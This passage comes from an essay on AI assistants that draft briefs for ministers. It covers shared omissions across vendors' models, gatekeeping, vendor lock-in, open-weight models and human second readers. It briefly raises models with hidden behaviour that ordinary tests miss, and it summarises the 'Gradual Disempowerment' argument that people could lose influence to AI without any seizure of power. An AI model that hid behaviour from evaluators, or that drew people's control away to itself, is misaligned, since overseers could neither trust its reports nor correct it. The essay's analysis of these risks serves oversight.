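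Buying assistants from different vendors removes only some of the overlap in their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

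Those tests had known right answers, so they don't show how often two models leave the same fact out of a brief. A government could find out by giving 50 old folders to each of its models and counting the critical facts that every brief omits. The test should include some briefs written by people for comparison, since private secretaries with the same training may also leave out the same facts.

### Could assistants weaken the old gatekeepers?

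Human gatekeepers already had power over what leaders pay attention to, and a leader might use an assistant to take some of it back. The minister could search for the engineer's own words about the bearing instead of relying on the head of section's version. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg reportedly has an agent that gets him answers without going through layers of staff.

The Institute for Government says that British ministers can now ask a model, as well as an official, about an unfamiliar topic. This weakens officials' control over the flow of information and could make ministers better at challenging advice. But the institute also worries that ministers will become attached to superficial talking points, and that private offices will find it harder to decide what a minister should read first.

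The minister can also ask an assistant as many questions as she likes, even at midnight. She can ask who objected to the reopening, what would change the recommendation, and what a bearing does, which she might be embarrassed to ask an engineer. If she asked her department instead, each question could take days, and several people would have a chance to tidy up the answer before she saw it.

Assistants should be easier to investigate than human aides. An auditor can give an assistant the same folder twice, attributing an objection to a director in one version and to a junior engineer in the other, and compare the briefs. The same test wouldn't work on a chief of staff, who would remember the first folder. A minister who doesn't like the result can also change the model without anyone resigning or arguing about it.

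In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, government lawyers offered a counterargument, telling Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon is limited in how it can evaluate them (Fortune, 2026). They have a point if the danger is a hidden behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, because ordinary tests could miss it. But a reviewer can count the objections missing from 50 briefs without understanding the model's internal workings, and a chief of staff's reasoning is also fairly opaque.

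The bigger difficulty is that managers will adapt. They often decide which folders an assistant may search. If engineers' notes go straight to the minister, a nervous manager may ask the engineers to raise doubts by phone instead of writing them down. The minister would then have better access to notes that leave out those doubts.

The optimistic case applies much more to a minister who asks questions than to one who only reads what she is sent. If she only reads, an assistant that writes her brief from a summary of a summary adds another layer between her and the engineer.

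### Losing influence without anyone taking it

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over economies, culture and governments through many small decisions to hand work to AI, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Institutions serve people partly because they need people to run them. Officials can object, leak or refuse, but if software does their work, a government no longer depends on their cooperation. Kulveit and his colleagues doubt that formal controls such as voting would be enough on their own. They also expect a loss of influence in one area to worsen losses in the others, for example if companies that gain economic power use it to shape the rules.

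In the minister's department, five people might once have handled the engineer's memo on its way up, and any of them could have worried about the bearing and called the private office. With an assistant, the memo may go straight into a draft that one person reviews. The other four would have more time for other work but would lose the chance to raise a concern, even though nobody intended to silence them.

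One reply is that this danger largely disappears if each assistant faithfully serves its user. The minister could ask hers to warn her when she is approving things she doesn't understand, and voters could ask theirs to watch the minister. Once people saw that handing over control was hurting them, they would have little reason to continue.

But assistants can each follow their instructions and still produce an overall result that suits nobody. A minister who insists on slow human readers may answer Parliament later than a colleague who doesn't, so both feel pressure to do without human readers. She may also never ask for the warning.

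Another reply is that a department can reverse the process by hiring more readers, though this works only if people still know how to do the job. The Institute for Government points out that officials have traditionally built their expertise by gathering and synthesizing evidence, which models now do quickly. It suggests reserving some of these tasks for junior officials or training them more like apprentices.

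A minister's briefs could help test whether officials will lose influence, though not whether humanity as a whole will. A department could count how many people opened the original documents for each submission before and after it started using an assistant.

### Several vendors and portable settings

Many proposed remedies aim to avoid dependence on one supplier. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of AI and was looking to several vendors, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Britain's environment department, Defra, has a proof of concept for a single platform that would switch between locally hosted models and those of providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Defra's *AI assistant* describes the problem as slow procurement, mounting subscription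 costs and the risk of being locked into one vendor.

Contracts with several vendors should protect an office if one vendor raises prices, changes its terms or falls out with the government. They do little about omissions if the office uses one model at a time. The minister still gets one brief, and nobody will notice what the model left out unless somebody runs a second model. Running two models on every important folder would help more. If each misses 10% of critical facts and the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% would be missing from both briefs. If their misses were independent, the figure would be 1%.

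To choose between vendors, the office also needs to know how well each one performs. Newton-Rex suggested that the government keep transparent records of Humphrey's mistakes. These records would be more useful if they included omissions, which a buyer is least likely to notice during a trial.

Portable configuration means keeping the office's templates, exclusion rules and lists of critical facts in ordinary files that it can load into another product. This costs almost nothing and lets a new chief of staff see in one place what the old one had been leaving out. But the same files can produce different selections in a different model, and the signals an assistant has learned from the leader's habits may not transfer at all. The office should also keep 20 old folders, each with a list of what a good brief from it must contain. If the office has to switch models, it can test the replacement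 on these folders and find out within a day which kinds of facts the new model tends to omit.

### Models the government runs itself

In-house tools offer limited independence from vendors if they rely on vendors' models. Redbox was the government's own software, but it sent text to models from three American companies. The government gained control over the interface and how long it stored data, but little over what the models treated as important.

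A department has more control if it runs an open-weight model, one whose files anybody can download, on its own computers. No vendor can withdraw or update the model, or see the prompts. The department can keep the same version for years and rerun an old brief exactly, which would be useful after an accident. But it has to pay for the computers and the people to run them, and accept a model that may be weaker than the best commercial ones. The model also keeps the tendencies it got from training, so one that drops caveats will still drop them on the department's computers.

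### A person who reads the folder

A human second reader is the remedy least likely to miss the same things as the model, provided that person reads the documents before the brief. Reviewers who see only the brief add little. If they caught omissions at the same rate as the physicians who checked AI-drafted messages, they would reduce a 10% chance of missing a critical fact to about 7%.

Few offices could pay someone to read everything, since they bought the assistant to avoid that work. But they can pay someone to do it for decisions that are dangerous or hard to reverse. An engineer could spend a day reading the 300 pages about the bridge before she sees the brief, then send her own half page directly to the minister. Neither the vendor nor the chief of staff would then decide whether the minister hears about the third test.
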